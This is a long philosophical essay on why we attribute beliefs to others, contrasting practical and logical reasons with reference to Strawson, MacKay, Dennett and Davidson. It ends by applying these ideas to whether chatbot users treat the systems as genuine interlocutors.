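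Looking inside the stranger's brain probably would not let the traveller avoid charity. The traveller would need some way to tell which brain activity was a belief about rain, and the obvious way is to look for activity that occurs when it rains. That assumes the stranger is mostly right about rain. The researchers who found a representation of the board in a neural network that plays Othello made the same assumption about the network, because they looked for activity that matched the actual board.

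A better objection is that it is sometimes more sensible to attribute a false belief than a true one. If a child's teacher has told him that whales are fish, we should expect him to believe it. Richard Grandy suggested in 1973 that we should look for beliefs and desires connected with each other and with the world much as ours are. This fits Stich's point that we understand other people's mistakes by comparing them with our own. Grandy's suggestion improves on the simple rule of finding as much truth as possible, but an interpreter who follows it still has to credit the speaker with many beliefs.

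Whichever meaning the traveller chooses, she will be crediting the stranger with beliefs, so we don't have to assume that charity leads to only one interpretation. Kripke's example of plus and quus suggests that the evidence may always fit some other meaning too.

### Reasoning and pretending to reason

We can understand someone's words without taking them seriously. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) contrasts two attitudes we can take towards other people.

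We take the participant attitude in ordinary relationships. If someone treads on a man's hand, it may hurt just as much whether she did it by accident or out of contempt, but he will resent the contempt much more. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude and similar responses "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the good or ill will that other people show us.

Someone who takes the objective attitude sees a person as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. We tend to take it towards people we regard as deranged, but we can take it towards anyone for a while, out of curiosity or because we are tired of being involved. While taking it we can still feel fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson says that if our attitude towards someone is wholly objective, we can talk to him and even negotiate with him, but we can "at most pretend" to reason with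 him.

He doesn't spell out why, but the argument is probably something like this:

1. To reason with someone is to offer him considerations for him to weigh, and to be ready to weigh the ones he offers.
2. Someone who sees another person wholly as a thing to manage chooses her words only for their effect, and treats his replies only as signs of whether they are working.
3. So she cannot be reasoning with him, though she may pretend to.

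For example, a nurse wants a confused patient to take his tablets. She tells him that the king has sent them, because that story worked yesterday. If he objects that kings don't send people tablets, she tries a different story without considering whether he is right.

This argument applies only to people who are reasoning with someone, and anyone can stop doing that in a particular case. Strawson thinks it is "practically inconceivable", though not self-contradictory, that we could stop in every case, even if we came to believe that causes determine all behaviour.

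Dennett objects that Strawson ties treating someone as rational too closely to emotional involvement. A chess player can work out what her opponent believes and intends without any warmth, and a hunter can do the same with a tiger. The nurse also credits her patient with beliefs, since her story will work only if he thinks one should obey the king. So one can manage someone without denying that he has a mind.

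Dennett is right about this, and it limits what we can conclude from Strawson's contrast. We must credit people with beliefs to reason with them, but we may also do so to manipulate them. To reason with them, we must also let what they say count for or against our own beliefs. The woman who asks her friend the time does this too. If he says it is ten past four, she is ready to believe it because he said so, and perhaps to correct her watch.

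### Telling someone what he will choose

The Scottish neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that observing people also differs logically from addressing them. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay describes a man about to choose between porridge and prunes for breakfast. Suppose that physical laws fully determine what his brain will do, and that an observer knows its exact state and can calculate anything.

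If the observer keeps quiet, she can predict the man's choice. But if she hands him a note that says "porridge", his brain will no longer be in the state she based her prediction on. She can try to allow for the note's effect, but this may change what the note should say. She must then allow for the effect of the new note, and so on. MacKay says that for the man, the prediction is only an invitation to choose. By contrast, telling someone he is about to sneeze will not stop him once the sneeze has gone far enough.

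MacKay concludes that the prediction has no unconditional claim to the man's assent. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay (1970) explains that a prediction has such a claim if anyone who accepts the theory and data behind it is logically committed to accepting the prediction too. Eclipse predictions have such a claim because an eclipse will happen whether or not anybody believes it will.

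Sometimes the observer may be able to find a prediction that allows for its own effect. Suppose she calculates that the man will respond to her note like this:

| His response to "You will choose porridge" | What he chooses | Was the note correct? |
|---|---|---|
| He believes it | Porridge | Yes |
| He disbelieves it | Prunes | No |

According to Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, MacKay responded to the suggestion that an observer could compensate for the effect of her prediction. He answered that the man would be right to believe the note, but would also be right to disbelieve it. By contrast, someone who disbelieves a correct prediction of an eclipse is wrong.

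Coghill objects that the observer might also calculate that the man will believe the note. The man would then be right if he disbelieved it, but he would be unable to do so. This shows that MacKay's point about what the man would be correct to believe does not settle what he has the power to do. William Hasker raised a similar objection in 1978.

Coghill also accuses MacKay of a mistake about necessity. Let B be the state of the man's brain, A his choice of porridge, and □ "necessarily". These two claims are different:

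□(B → A)  
B → □A

The upper formula means that it is necessary that if his brain is in state B, he will choose porridge. The lower one means that if his brain is in state B, his choosing porridge is necessary in itself. Only the upper one follows from the assumption that physical laws determine his choice. The man can accept it as readily as the observer can, because it does not imply that his brain is in state B.

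Coghill tries to repair MacKay's argument by comparing two situations. If nobody tells the man anything, his brain is in state B and he chooses porridge. If the observer tells him the prediction, his brain is not in state B, so the prediction no longer applies and his choice remains open. But his brain will then be in some other state, and if physical laws determine everything, that state will determine what he does. His choice is then open only in the sense that the observer's original calculation doesn't settle it.

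These objections are mainly a problem for MacKay's attempt to show that people can choose freely in a deterministic world. A more modest part of his claim still holds. A man who is told what he will choose can accept or reject the prediction, and the speaker cannot simply expect him to accept it as he would accept the date of an eclipse.

This is still not enough to show that the man has beliefs. An electrician could build a lamp that goes off when someone types "on" and comes on when someone types "off". Nobody could type a correct prediction into the lamp, but we have no reason to say that it believes or disbelieves what people type. The man, unlike the lamp, can assent to a prediction, and MacKay assumes this from the start.

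In *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, MacKay (1985) extends his argument to conversations. When two people talk, each forms a picture of the other's aims and standards, which includes something of how the other sees him. A complete description of one of them would therefore depend partly on what the other is thinking. If physical laws determine everything, a silent third person could in principle describe them both completely, but neither of the two could have a complete description that he was bound to accept regardless of what he thought of it.

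MacKay says that if we step out of dialogue with people, even in imagination, we can reduce them to "mere objects of scrutiny" and fail to see that they are conscious. He compares this to a visual illusion that we can correct by changing our standpoint.

But MacKay's argument concerns complete descriptions, which nobody has. Coghill quotes a passage in which MacKay allows that if a description is vague enough, the person it describes may have almost as much reason to accept it as an outside observer does. A woman can tell her husband that he will have porridge, as he does every morning, and be right. So we can hold a real conversation with someone and still find him fairly predictable.

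### What we must believe and what is true

In 1968, the year Malcolm published his argument, Barry Stroud questioned the arguments that philosophers call transcendental. Such an argument starts from something we cannot help doing, such as thinking or speaking, and concludes that something else must be true for this to be possible. Stroud objected that it usually shows only that we must *believe* the other thing. To show that it is true, we would need a further premise, such as that a statement is meaningful only if we can find out whether it is true. With a premise that strong, we might not need the rest of the argument.

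MacKay mentions a waxworks visitor who asks a wax policeman the way. To ask, the visitor must take the figure for someone who may understand and reply, even though it is made of wax. Block's imaginary machine, which looks up its answers in a table, raises the same difficulty. We would have to interpret its words charitably to have a conversation with it, but this would not show that it had beliefs.

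Davidson has a partial reply. He imagines an interpreter who knows everything about the world except what a certain speaker means and believes. She too would have to use charity, so she would judge most of the speaker's beliefs to be true. Since she is never wrong about the world, most of them would be true. If this works, it shows that a speaker cannot be mistaken about nearly everything. But it assumes a speaker with beliefs to interpret, so it does not help with the waxwork.

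Strawson, whose earlier work was one of Stroud's targets, largely accepted the criticism in 1985. He thought we do not need to prove that other people have minds, because we cannot seriously doubt it. *Freedom and Resentment* had already made a similar point, describing our commitment to ordinary relationships as part of the general framework of human life, which does not come up for review as particular cases do. This attitude is sensible towards people in general, but it doesn't tell us what to think about a doubtful case, such as a motionless policeman in a museum.

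Dennett agrees with the philosophers who say that we cannot give up the intentional stance altogether. He thinks this shows only that we, as persons, cannot limit ourselves to purely physical descriptions. It does not rule out a complete physical theory being true of human beings. Nor does it guarantee that there will always be someone to take the stance towards, since some disaster might leave us all incapable of reasoning next week.

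Malcolm suggested a motto for believers in mechanism: "One cannot speak, therefore one must be silent." Dennett asks how a mechanist could follow this motto or endorse its "therefore". Someone who falls silent because he has drawn a conclusion is still reasoning, so he must still regard himself as having beliefs.

Stroud's objection is weaker when applied to the speaker herself. If a woman really is asserting something, and asserting is intentional, then she has an intention and does not merely have to believe that she does. Churchland could still question whether "asserting" is the right description. But when she takes her friend to be answering her, she could also be wrong because he may not be answering at all.

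### What a questioner is committed to

The argument that best survives these objections combines Malcolm's point about asserting with Davidson's about interpretation:

1. Someone who asks a question and takes the reply as an answer takes it as something her partner meant to say.
2. She must also take it to mean one thing rather than another, and she can do this only by crediting him with many beliefs that are mostly true and coherent by her lights.
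3. So as long as she takes the reply as his answer, she cannot consistently deny that he has beliefs and intentions.

The argument for crediting a conversation partner with beliefs and intentions holds even if everything the partner does has a complete physical explanation. It also holds if the partner is lying, because a liar has to know what his words mean and intend to deceive someone.

A listener can avoid crediting a particular speaker with beliefs and intentions by treating the words as she treats those of the speaking clock, but it is much harder to do this in every case. Dennett quotes J. E. Llewelyn, who pointed out in 1966 that someone who claims we could do without intentional descriptions is addressing at least one person, even if only himself. The speaker cannot regard that person only as an object while trying to convince him. Malcolm left mechanists free to deny that anyone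 else had intentions, but a mechanist who wants to persuade somebody of this cannot consistently deny that person's intentions.

The argument does not establish which things really are partners in conversation, and appearances can be misleading even when a real person is present. MacKay imagines a secret agent called Bloggs, who has a family and hates classical music, pretending to be Joe, a bachelor who loves it. People who talk to Joe may form a clear impression of his opinions, but the only person in front of them is Bloggs, who does not hold those opinions.

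MacKay thought that a typical artificial intelligence program of the 1980s resembled Joe without a Bloggs. It displayed a personality by following rules, which gave no reason to think that anyone was there. He left open whether engineers could one day build a system that did for a conscious person what a brain does.

A woman asks a chatbot when to leave for the 4:10 train, and it replies "3:50." If she has reason to think its replies to such questions are reliable, she can treat this one as she would a speaking clock's announcement. If she takes it as advice from something that has understood her problem, she is crediting the chatbot with beliefs and cannot consistently deny that it has any. She may still be mistaken about the chatbot, as a visitor to a waxworks is when he takes a wax figure for a person.

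## Whether the two necessities are one

When a woman asks her friend the time, she usually has both a practical and a logical reason for crediting him with beliefs. She could not predict his reply from the state of his brain cells, and she could not consistently take it as an answer while denying that he meant anything by it. The two reasons seem to differ on at least five points, though they are easy to mistake for one because they so often occur together.

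| | Practical reason | Logical reason |
|---|---|---|
| What aim it depends on | Predicting, explaining or repairing something | Asking, telling or reasoning with somebody |
| Whether better computing would end it | Often, if the aim is to predict | No |
| Whom it binds | Anyone who has no better description to use | Anyone who talks with somebody, however clever |
| How a wrong attribution comes to light | Predictions fail, or repairs do not work | It turns out that nobody was answering |
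| What refusing costs | A useful method | The conversation itself |

A chess player who overrates a program soon finds out, because it plays worse than she expected. But people can be mistaken about an interlocutor however many correct predictions they make. Someone who rings a cinema every week may know the recorded announcement by heart and still believe that a person is reading it out live. He will discover his mistake when he asks a question and the voice carries on without answering.

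### The case for two necessities

The best evidence that the practical and logical reasons are distinct is that a person can have either one without the other. A chess player has a practical reason to attribute goals to the program she is playing against, but not the logical reason, because she isn't talking with it.

The opposite case, in which attributing a mind is logically but not practically necessary, is less obvious. Suppose a man has said "Fine, thanks" every morning for thirty years when his wife asks how he slept. She can predict his words from his habit alone, so she has no practical need to mention what he believes. But to take them as an answer, she must suppose that he has understood her question and means to reply. If she comes to think that he says them in his sleep, she can still predict them correctly, but she will stop regarding them as an answer.

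Physics is also inadequate for the two women in different ways. The chess player would need about 32 years to trace the program's calculations, but she would then know its move. The wife could spend 32 years studying her husband's brain and learn exactly how his lips will move. If her results left open whether he means what he says, she would still have to decide whether he does. If she concluded from them that he does mean it, she would be attributing a mind to him.

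### Communicating within the intentional stance

In *Mechanism and Responsibility*, Dennett rejects a sharp division of this kind. He thinks MacKay and Strawson make too much of the difference between observing people and dealing with them personally. In his view, communicating is one of the things we may try to do once we have taken the intentional stance, not "a separable and higher stance".

He relies on an account of communication by the philosopher Paul Grice. Suppose a farmer wants a trespasser to leave. He could throw stones, which would probably work on a tiger as well as on a man. If he says "Please leave" instead, he intends:

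- that the man will leave;
- that the man will recognise that the farmer intends this;
- that the man will leave because he recognises it.

The farmer could not have these intentions without already crediting the man with beliefs, so communicating requires taking the intentional stance. But we can take the stance without communicating, since the farmer can still credit the man with beliefs even if they share no language.

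In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett describes what a creature needs before it can communicate in words. A dog may want its supper and believe that begging will bring it without having any beliefs about what its master believes. To the dog, the master may be just a supper machine that begging sets off. Similarly, someone who puts a coin in a sweet machine does not suppose that the coin tells the machine what he wants.

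Dennett calls a creature that has beliefs about beliefs a second-order intentional system. His correspondent Peter Ashley thought his dog might be one. She wanted the chair he was sitting in, so she scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have intended him to believe she wanted to go out. But if she usually scratched to have the door opened, she may have learned only that scratching brings him to the door. Dennett would find the case more convincing if she had done something new to deceive Ashley, such as looking out of the window and growling suspiciously.

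Dennett thinks that only a creature capable of second-order attitudes, such as beliefs about beliefs, can communicate in words. On this account, we attribute more layers of belief to a friend when we question him than to a dog when we predict its behavior. But the extra layers are still beliefs, so we never begin making a new kind of attribution.

This is a good argument that we attribute the same sort of states to dogs and to friends, but it does not show that we always do so for the same reason. If our reasons differ, a change in circumstances could give us reason to stop in one case but not in the other.

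Repair provides another argument that the two necessities are one. Someone who mends a clock while insisting that clocks have no function is in much the same position as someone who asks the time while insisting that nobody has beliefs. He can move the gears, but he cannot regard this as a repair. So attributing functions can be part of an activity such as repair, as well as a way of coping with complexity.

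The comparison works up to a point. If Searle is right that people assign functions, the man can solve his problem by deciding what he wants the clock to do. The woman can't solve hers the same way, because whether her friend knows the time depends on him.

### The Martian's wager

Dennett's story about the Martians who see human beings as masses of particles has a sequel that bears on this dispute. In *True Believers*, one of the Martians enters a predicting contest with a human being. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. Her replies suggest that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way.

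The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate everything that happens on the way, including that the car will slow down at a junction five miles from the house because otherwise it would hit another car. The human knows nothing about the junction, so his success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how the human knew that the person who got out to buy the wine would get back in.

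Dennett then points out a flaw in his own story. To compete with the human, the Martian must regard him as having made a prediction and wanting to win. The Martian has therefore found in one human the pattern he was supposed to have missed in all of them. The human could disguise himself as a Martian, but Dennett thinks this might obscure the point that the Martian cannot entirely avoid the intentional stance.

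This is why Dennett calls the stance unavoidable, though only relative to our interests, such as learning what other people know. That fits the view that the two necessities are one.

But the wager is awkward for the view that we need the intentional stance only because things are too complex for us. Nothing about the human is too complex for the Martian, so complexity cannot be why he must credit the human with a prediction. If he instead calculated which signals would make the human hand over a coin, and sent them, he would get the coin without having won a bet.

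### Whether practical attributions presuppose a mind

*Intentionality, Function and Description*, the blog post that separated the two reasons, begins by complaining that Dennett never really explains how "a bag of molecules" can take an intentional stance. Somebody has to take it, and that person must already want something. This suggests that the practical reason depends on an attribution that we do not make for practical reasons:

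1. Someone has a practical reason to attribute a belief only if she has an aim and thinks that the attribution will serve it.
2. If she gives this as her reason, she attributes that aim and that thought to herself.
3. She does not attribute them to herself because she finds herself too complex to predict in any other way.
4. So anyone who gives a practical reason has made at least one attribution on some other ground.

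For example, an engineer might say she talks about a program's beliefs because she wants to fix the program. She has not studied her own movements and found that assuming a desire to fix it is the best way to predict them.

Dennett finds similar ideas in Stuart Hampshire and Wilfrid Sellars. He summarises them as saying that nobody can have a view of the world without having beliefs, have beliefs without having intentions, or have intentions without viewing oneself as a rational agent. The last step seems too strong, because a dog can act on its beliefs without attributing any to itself. In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett himself calls it a mistake to think that whoever believes something must also believe that she believes it. The argument therefore applies to people who give practical reasons, but not to every creature that acts on them.

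It also doesn't cover the friend, because the engineer could attribute an aim to herself and deny that anyone else has one, much as Malcolm allowed mechanists to deny other people's intentions. She probably learned her physics from teachers and writers whom she took to be telling her something, but a clever enough Martian might have worked it all out alone. So there is at least one attribution that the practical reason cannot explain, but it need not be to an interlocutor.

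### Whether conversation depends on a shortcut

Perhaps the dependence runs the other way, and human beings can have interlocutors only because the intentional stance works so well in practice. A hearer has a second or two to work out what someone has said before her turn to speak. She can do this by assuming that the speaker has sensible beliefs and wants sensible things, which lets her quickly anticipate what he will say and do, whereas she could never do it by studying his brain.

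Dennett says we expect to be able to communicate with people because we presume they are rational. When a new acquaintance responds oddly, we first suppose that he did not hear us or does not know English. In extreme cases we may give up the intentional stance towards him. If the stranger in the mountain hut had nodded at random, the traveller could never have learned what "teme" meant, whatever was going on in the stranger's mind.

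Conversation also depends on functional descriptions. If a friend on the telephone seems to say that it is half past forty, the listener will suspect a fault in the line before she suspects that he cannot tell the time.

The blog post ends with the question of what would follow if we had to attribute minds on practical grounds to keep what we say intelligible. One consequence is that the practical reason would be harder to reject than the example of the chess computer suggests. A player who won't attribute goals to the computer may lose the game, but someone who rejected every attribution she had made only because it worked could not understand what anyone said to her, including an argument for rejecting those attributions.

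Our understanding of one another would also be open to error throughout, since, as the post points out, citing Kripke, attributions made because they work are always fallible. The woman could be wrong about what her friend means by any one word, just as an engineer could be wrong to think that a device adds. But she cannot suppose both that she has misunderstood everything he ever said and that he has just told her so.

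The intentional stance may be our only way to find out what a speaker means, but that would not make the logical reason for attributing minds a practical one. A creature that could find out what he means in some other way would still have to take him to mean it. Similarly, people who play chess by post depend on the postal service, but the rules of chess do not mention the post, and people who meet to play have to follow the same rules.

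### A tiger, a patient and a perfect predictor

Dennett describes a hunter who stalks a tiger by thinking about what he would do if someone were hunting him. The hunter has a purely practical reason to attribute beliefs to the tiger. He is not trying to tell it anything, and he does not want it to know he is there. Both Dennett and those who separate the two necessities can therefore accept that attributing a mind to something does not require conversing with it.

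The boundary is less clear when someone meets a bear on a narrow path. Dennett mentions people who claim to have reached an understanding with a bear in this situation. A man who stands aside because this usually makes bears walk past is doing much the same as someone who throws stones to make them leave. But if he hopes the bear will see that he means to let it pass, he is trying to communicate in something like Grice's sense. Dennett can explain such cases easily, because he thinks of communicating as one more thing we can try within the stance.

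Dennett's example of an asylum patient is a harder case for him. The patient is "obsessively counter-suggestive", which means that he does the opposite of what people suggest. If an attendant wants him to eat his dinner, she tells him not to. She is relying on a known pattern in his behaviour, not on what it would be reasonable for him to do, and Dennett classes this as a use of the design stance. She probably still has to assume that the patient understands the word "eat". But she has only a practical reason to assume this, and she would lose it if she found that ringing a bell worked just as well.

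Later she asks him whether he is in pain, because she wants to know. If he says no, she may treat this as a symptom, like a high temperature, and conclude from his usual pattern that he is in pain. If she instead accepts it as his answer, she has to suppose that he means it. The difference from dinner is that she is now asking him something. He is no more complex than he was then, and she is no worse at predicting him.

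The clearest test is a perfect predictor, who can calculate every sound you will make. Suppose she asks to borrow your umbrella, already knowing that you will say yes. If she took it without asking, she would not have your permission, however certain she was that you would have given it. Your saying yes gives her permission only if you understand her and mean to agree.

Dennett could reply that the predictor's reason is practical after all, because she wants permission and no other description of you serves that purpose. That is true if "practical" only means that the need depends on an aim. Both she and the chess player could escape the need by giving up their aims, but the chess player could also escape it and still predict the program's moves by running a copy of the program. The predictor has no such alternative, because permission requires someone to give it.

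The predictor is also the hardest case for the view that the logical reason rests on the practical one. She doesn't need a shortcut to know what you will say, yet she must still credit you with beliefs and intentions. The view is more plausible as an account of how people manage to talk to each other than of what talking requires.

### Thermometers and testimony

Both reasons seem to apply to a chatbot, because its users cannot predict its behavior from its weights and they talk with it. Sometimes they also act on what it tells them, which raises the question of what doing so commits them to.

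When a nurse reads 39.2 degrees on a thermometer, she relies on a physical link between the patient's temperature and the display. If the reading is wrong, she will say that the thermometer is faulty. If the patient's mother says that he has a fever, the nurse relies on the mother having noticed something and meaning to report it. If the mother is wrong, she was mistaken or lying, and the nurse may ask her why she thought so. Philosophers call the mother's report testimony.

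A chatbot produces sentences, as the mother does, but so do some instruments. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a thermostat that displays the sentence "The temperature is 70.3 F". The sentence is true although the thermostat has no intentions, because its designers meant it to state truths. The paper also describes a bank's automatic message to "Samuel", sent to an email account that a father and son of that name share. The message is about only one of them, though nobody at the bank had either in mind. The paper argues that a chatbot's sentences can likewise be true or false because of what its designers intended.

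Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that the outputs could have literal meanings only if the models had certain kinds of intentions, and that it is implausible that the models have them. This view seems hard to reconcile with how easily people use the outputs. But even if it is right, a user could still learn from the outputs, as she can learn a tree's age from its rings, which have no linguistic meaning.

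A woman who asks a chatbot when to leave for the 4:10 train can rely on its reply, "3:50", as she relies on the speaking clock. If she checks the reply by subtracting the twenty minutes it takes to reach the station, she is relying on her own arithmetic. She is committed to treating the chatbot as more than an instrument only if she takes its word for it, as she would take a friend's.

The chatbot becomes harder to treat as an instrument as the conversation continues. Suppose she mentions a heavy suitcase, and it replies, "Then I'd allow ten minutes more." To see that this means 3:40, she has to read the new reply in light of the old one, and the easiest way is to assume that something is keeping track of her plans. In cases like this, a person makes the assumption for a practical reason but also needs it to understand the conversation.

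She can make the assumption without believing it. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats such exchanges as a kind of make-believe, and connects this account with how people learn from scientific instruments. A reader of a detective story also has to keep track of what the detective believes, but does not conclude that the detective exists. Unlike the reader, the woman is going to act on the result. Her pretence is harmless if she has independent evidence that the times are reliable. But she is no longer just pretending if her only reason to trust them is that the chatbot seems to understand her problem.

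Crediting a system with beliefs does not commit anyone to treating it as a member of the moral community. Dennett thinks this is a separate choice, which he calls taking the personal stance. He wrote in 1973 that nobody is guilty of a monstrosity for dismembering a chess computer, or even a robot "with whom one has long conversations". People may find the two choices hard to separate, but he thinks they are logically distinct.

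### What answers when a chatbot answers

If the woman does credit something with beliefs, it is not obvious what that thing is. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls it a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Chalmers uses the term to leave open whether the system has real beliefs.

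*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports five conditions that Chalmers thinks an interlocutor should meet. The interlocutor should actually process what the user types and produce the replies, persist throughout the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, really have the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires it appears to have, and be a single unified system.

The language model is a poor candidate, because it is an abstract set of calculations that does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently across conversations. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because a data centre in New York may process one message and another in Texas the next, while each machine also works on other people's conversations.

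Chalmers considers a "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines run it. But some services switch between models during a conversation, so he prefers a "thread", a series of virtual instances that each take over the conversation from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares the virtual interlocutor to an online shopping cart, which is one cart that a customer can use even though many machines around the world maintain it.

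The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the persisting interlocutor is an illusion. He believes that only the written record connects one step of a conversation with the next, and that this is not enough to make a single mind. The problem can arise within one short reply, since a model may produce "3:50" in several steps.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that there is a richer connection. While a model processes each word or piece of a word, it stores numbers that later steps can consult. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, there are 80 layers with eight channels of this kind in each. When the model has already processed 100 pieces of text, the next step can therefore draw on

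8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate links to the earlier pieces, each carrying 128 numbers. Because of these links, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread, even if this means that a conversation that switches models has more than one interlocutor. Birch might answer that another copy of the model could recalculate all these numbers from the written record. They do add a direct causal connection between earlier and later steps, however, and many philosophers think that such connections are what make someone the same person over time.

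Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue instead that the mind belongs to a character that emerges in the conversation as the user and the model each try to anticipate the other. On this view, any number of models can be involved, as long as the character's later states build on its earlier ones.

Keeling and Street compare this with two people, Roberta and Callum, playing Dungeons and Dragons as a queen and a bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do from her desire for order at court, but he can predict it just as well from Roberta's beliefs about the queen and Roberta's wish to keep the game going. The two players' minds explain everything that four minds would, so Keeling and Street do not count the queen and the bard as having minds. They think chatbots are different because a language model, unlike a player,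 has no coherent psychology of its own apart from the characters it produces.

They also don't think users simply imagine the character, as Chuck in the film *Cast Away* imagines that a volleyball called Wilson is his friend. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and they separately predicted Wilson's behaviour from its supposed thoughts, the brothers would have no reason to agree. But two users who make the same guess about how a chatbot will respond can test it and correct themselves in the same way.

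This is a good reason to think there is a real pattern in the chatbot's replies. It is a reason to think the chatbot has a mind only if Dennett is right that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. Keeling and Street say they are assuming this view, not defending it. Block's imaginary machine, which looks up its replies in a table, would also pass their test, since two people could correct their guesses about it in the same way.

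Quasi-beliefs raise the same problem for the woman with a train to catch. She has a practical reason to attribute them to the chatbot, because doing so helps her predict what it will say. But if she takes its reply as an answer, she must either credit it with more than quasi-beliefs or hold that quasi-beliefs are enough for answering someone. If they are enough, it is hard to see how they differ from beliefs, at least in conversation. Congdon (2025) complains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers largely avoids the interesting problems about what we are interacting with by concentrating on the mechanics.

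The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever drop the prefix. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) reports that they defend a "Whole Hog Thesis", according to which ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that knows, wants and wonders about things. They argue that people make sense of chatbots by attributing a range of attitudes and abilities to them together. Davidson says something similar about interpreting a stranger, but successfully interpreting a chatbot this way does not prove that it has a mind.

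*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a more cautious view. It holds that the everyday practice of attributing minds to language models gives us some reason to credit them with knowledge, beliefs and desires, though further evidence could overturn it. It recommends greater caution about consciousness. However, everyday practice is weak evidence by itself, since people also attribute minds to gadgets merely because they behave unpredictably.

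The computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) against relying on the intentional stance for language models. Researchers had long used words like "belief" as shorthand for well-defined processes in a computer. Shanahan thought this was no longer safe, because language models had become so convincing that people might take the shorthand literally. His warning applies especially to the practical reason. An attribution that is harmless when an engineer uses it to fix an operating system may mislead someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot.

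By 2025, Shanahan was willing to say that chatbots might be "worthy partners in philosophical discussion". In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he considers the objection that their words are not really their own. He replies that it is then unclear whose words they are, since he could not find many of the most striking phrases on the internet. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that chatbots only copy, but new phrases do not show that anyone means them, since a kaleidoscope also produces patterns that nobody has seen before. A philosopher can still check whether the conclusion of a chatbot's argument follows, but if she sincerely asks the chatbot what it meant by one of the steps, she is treating it as an interlocutor.
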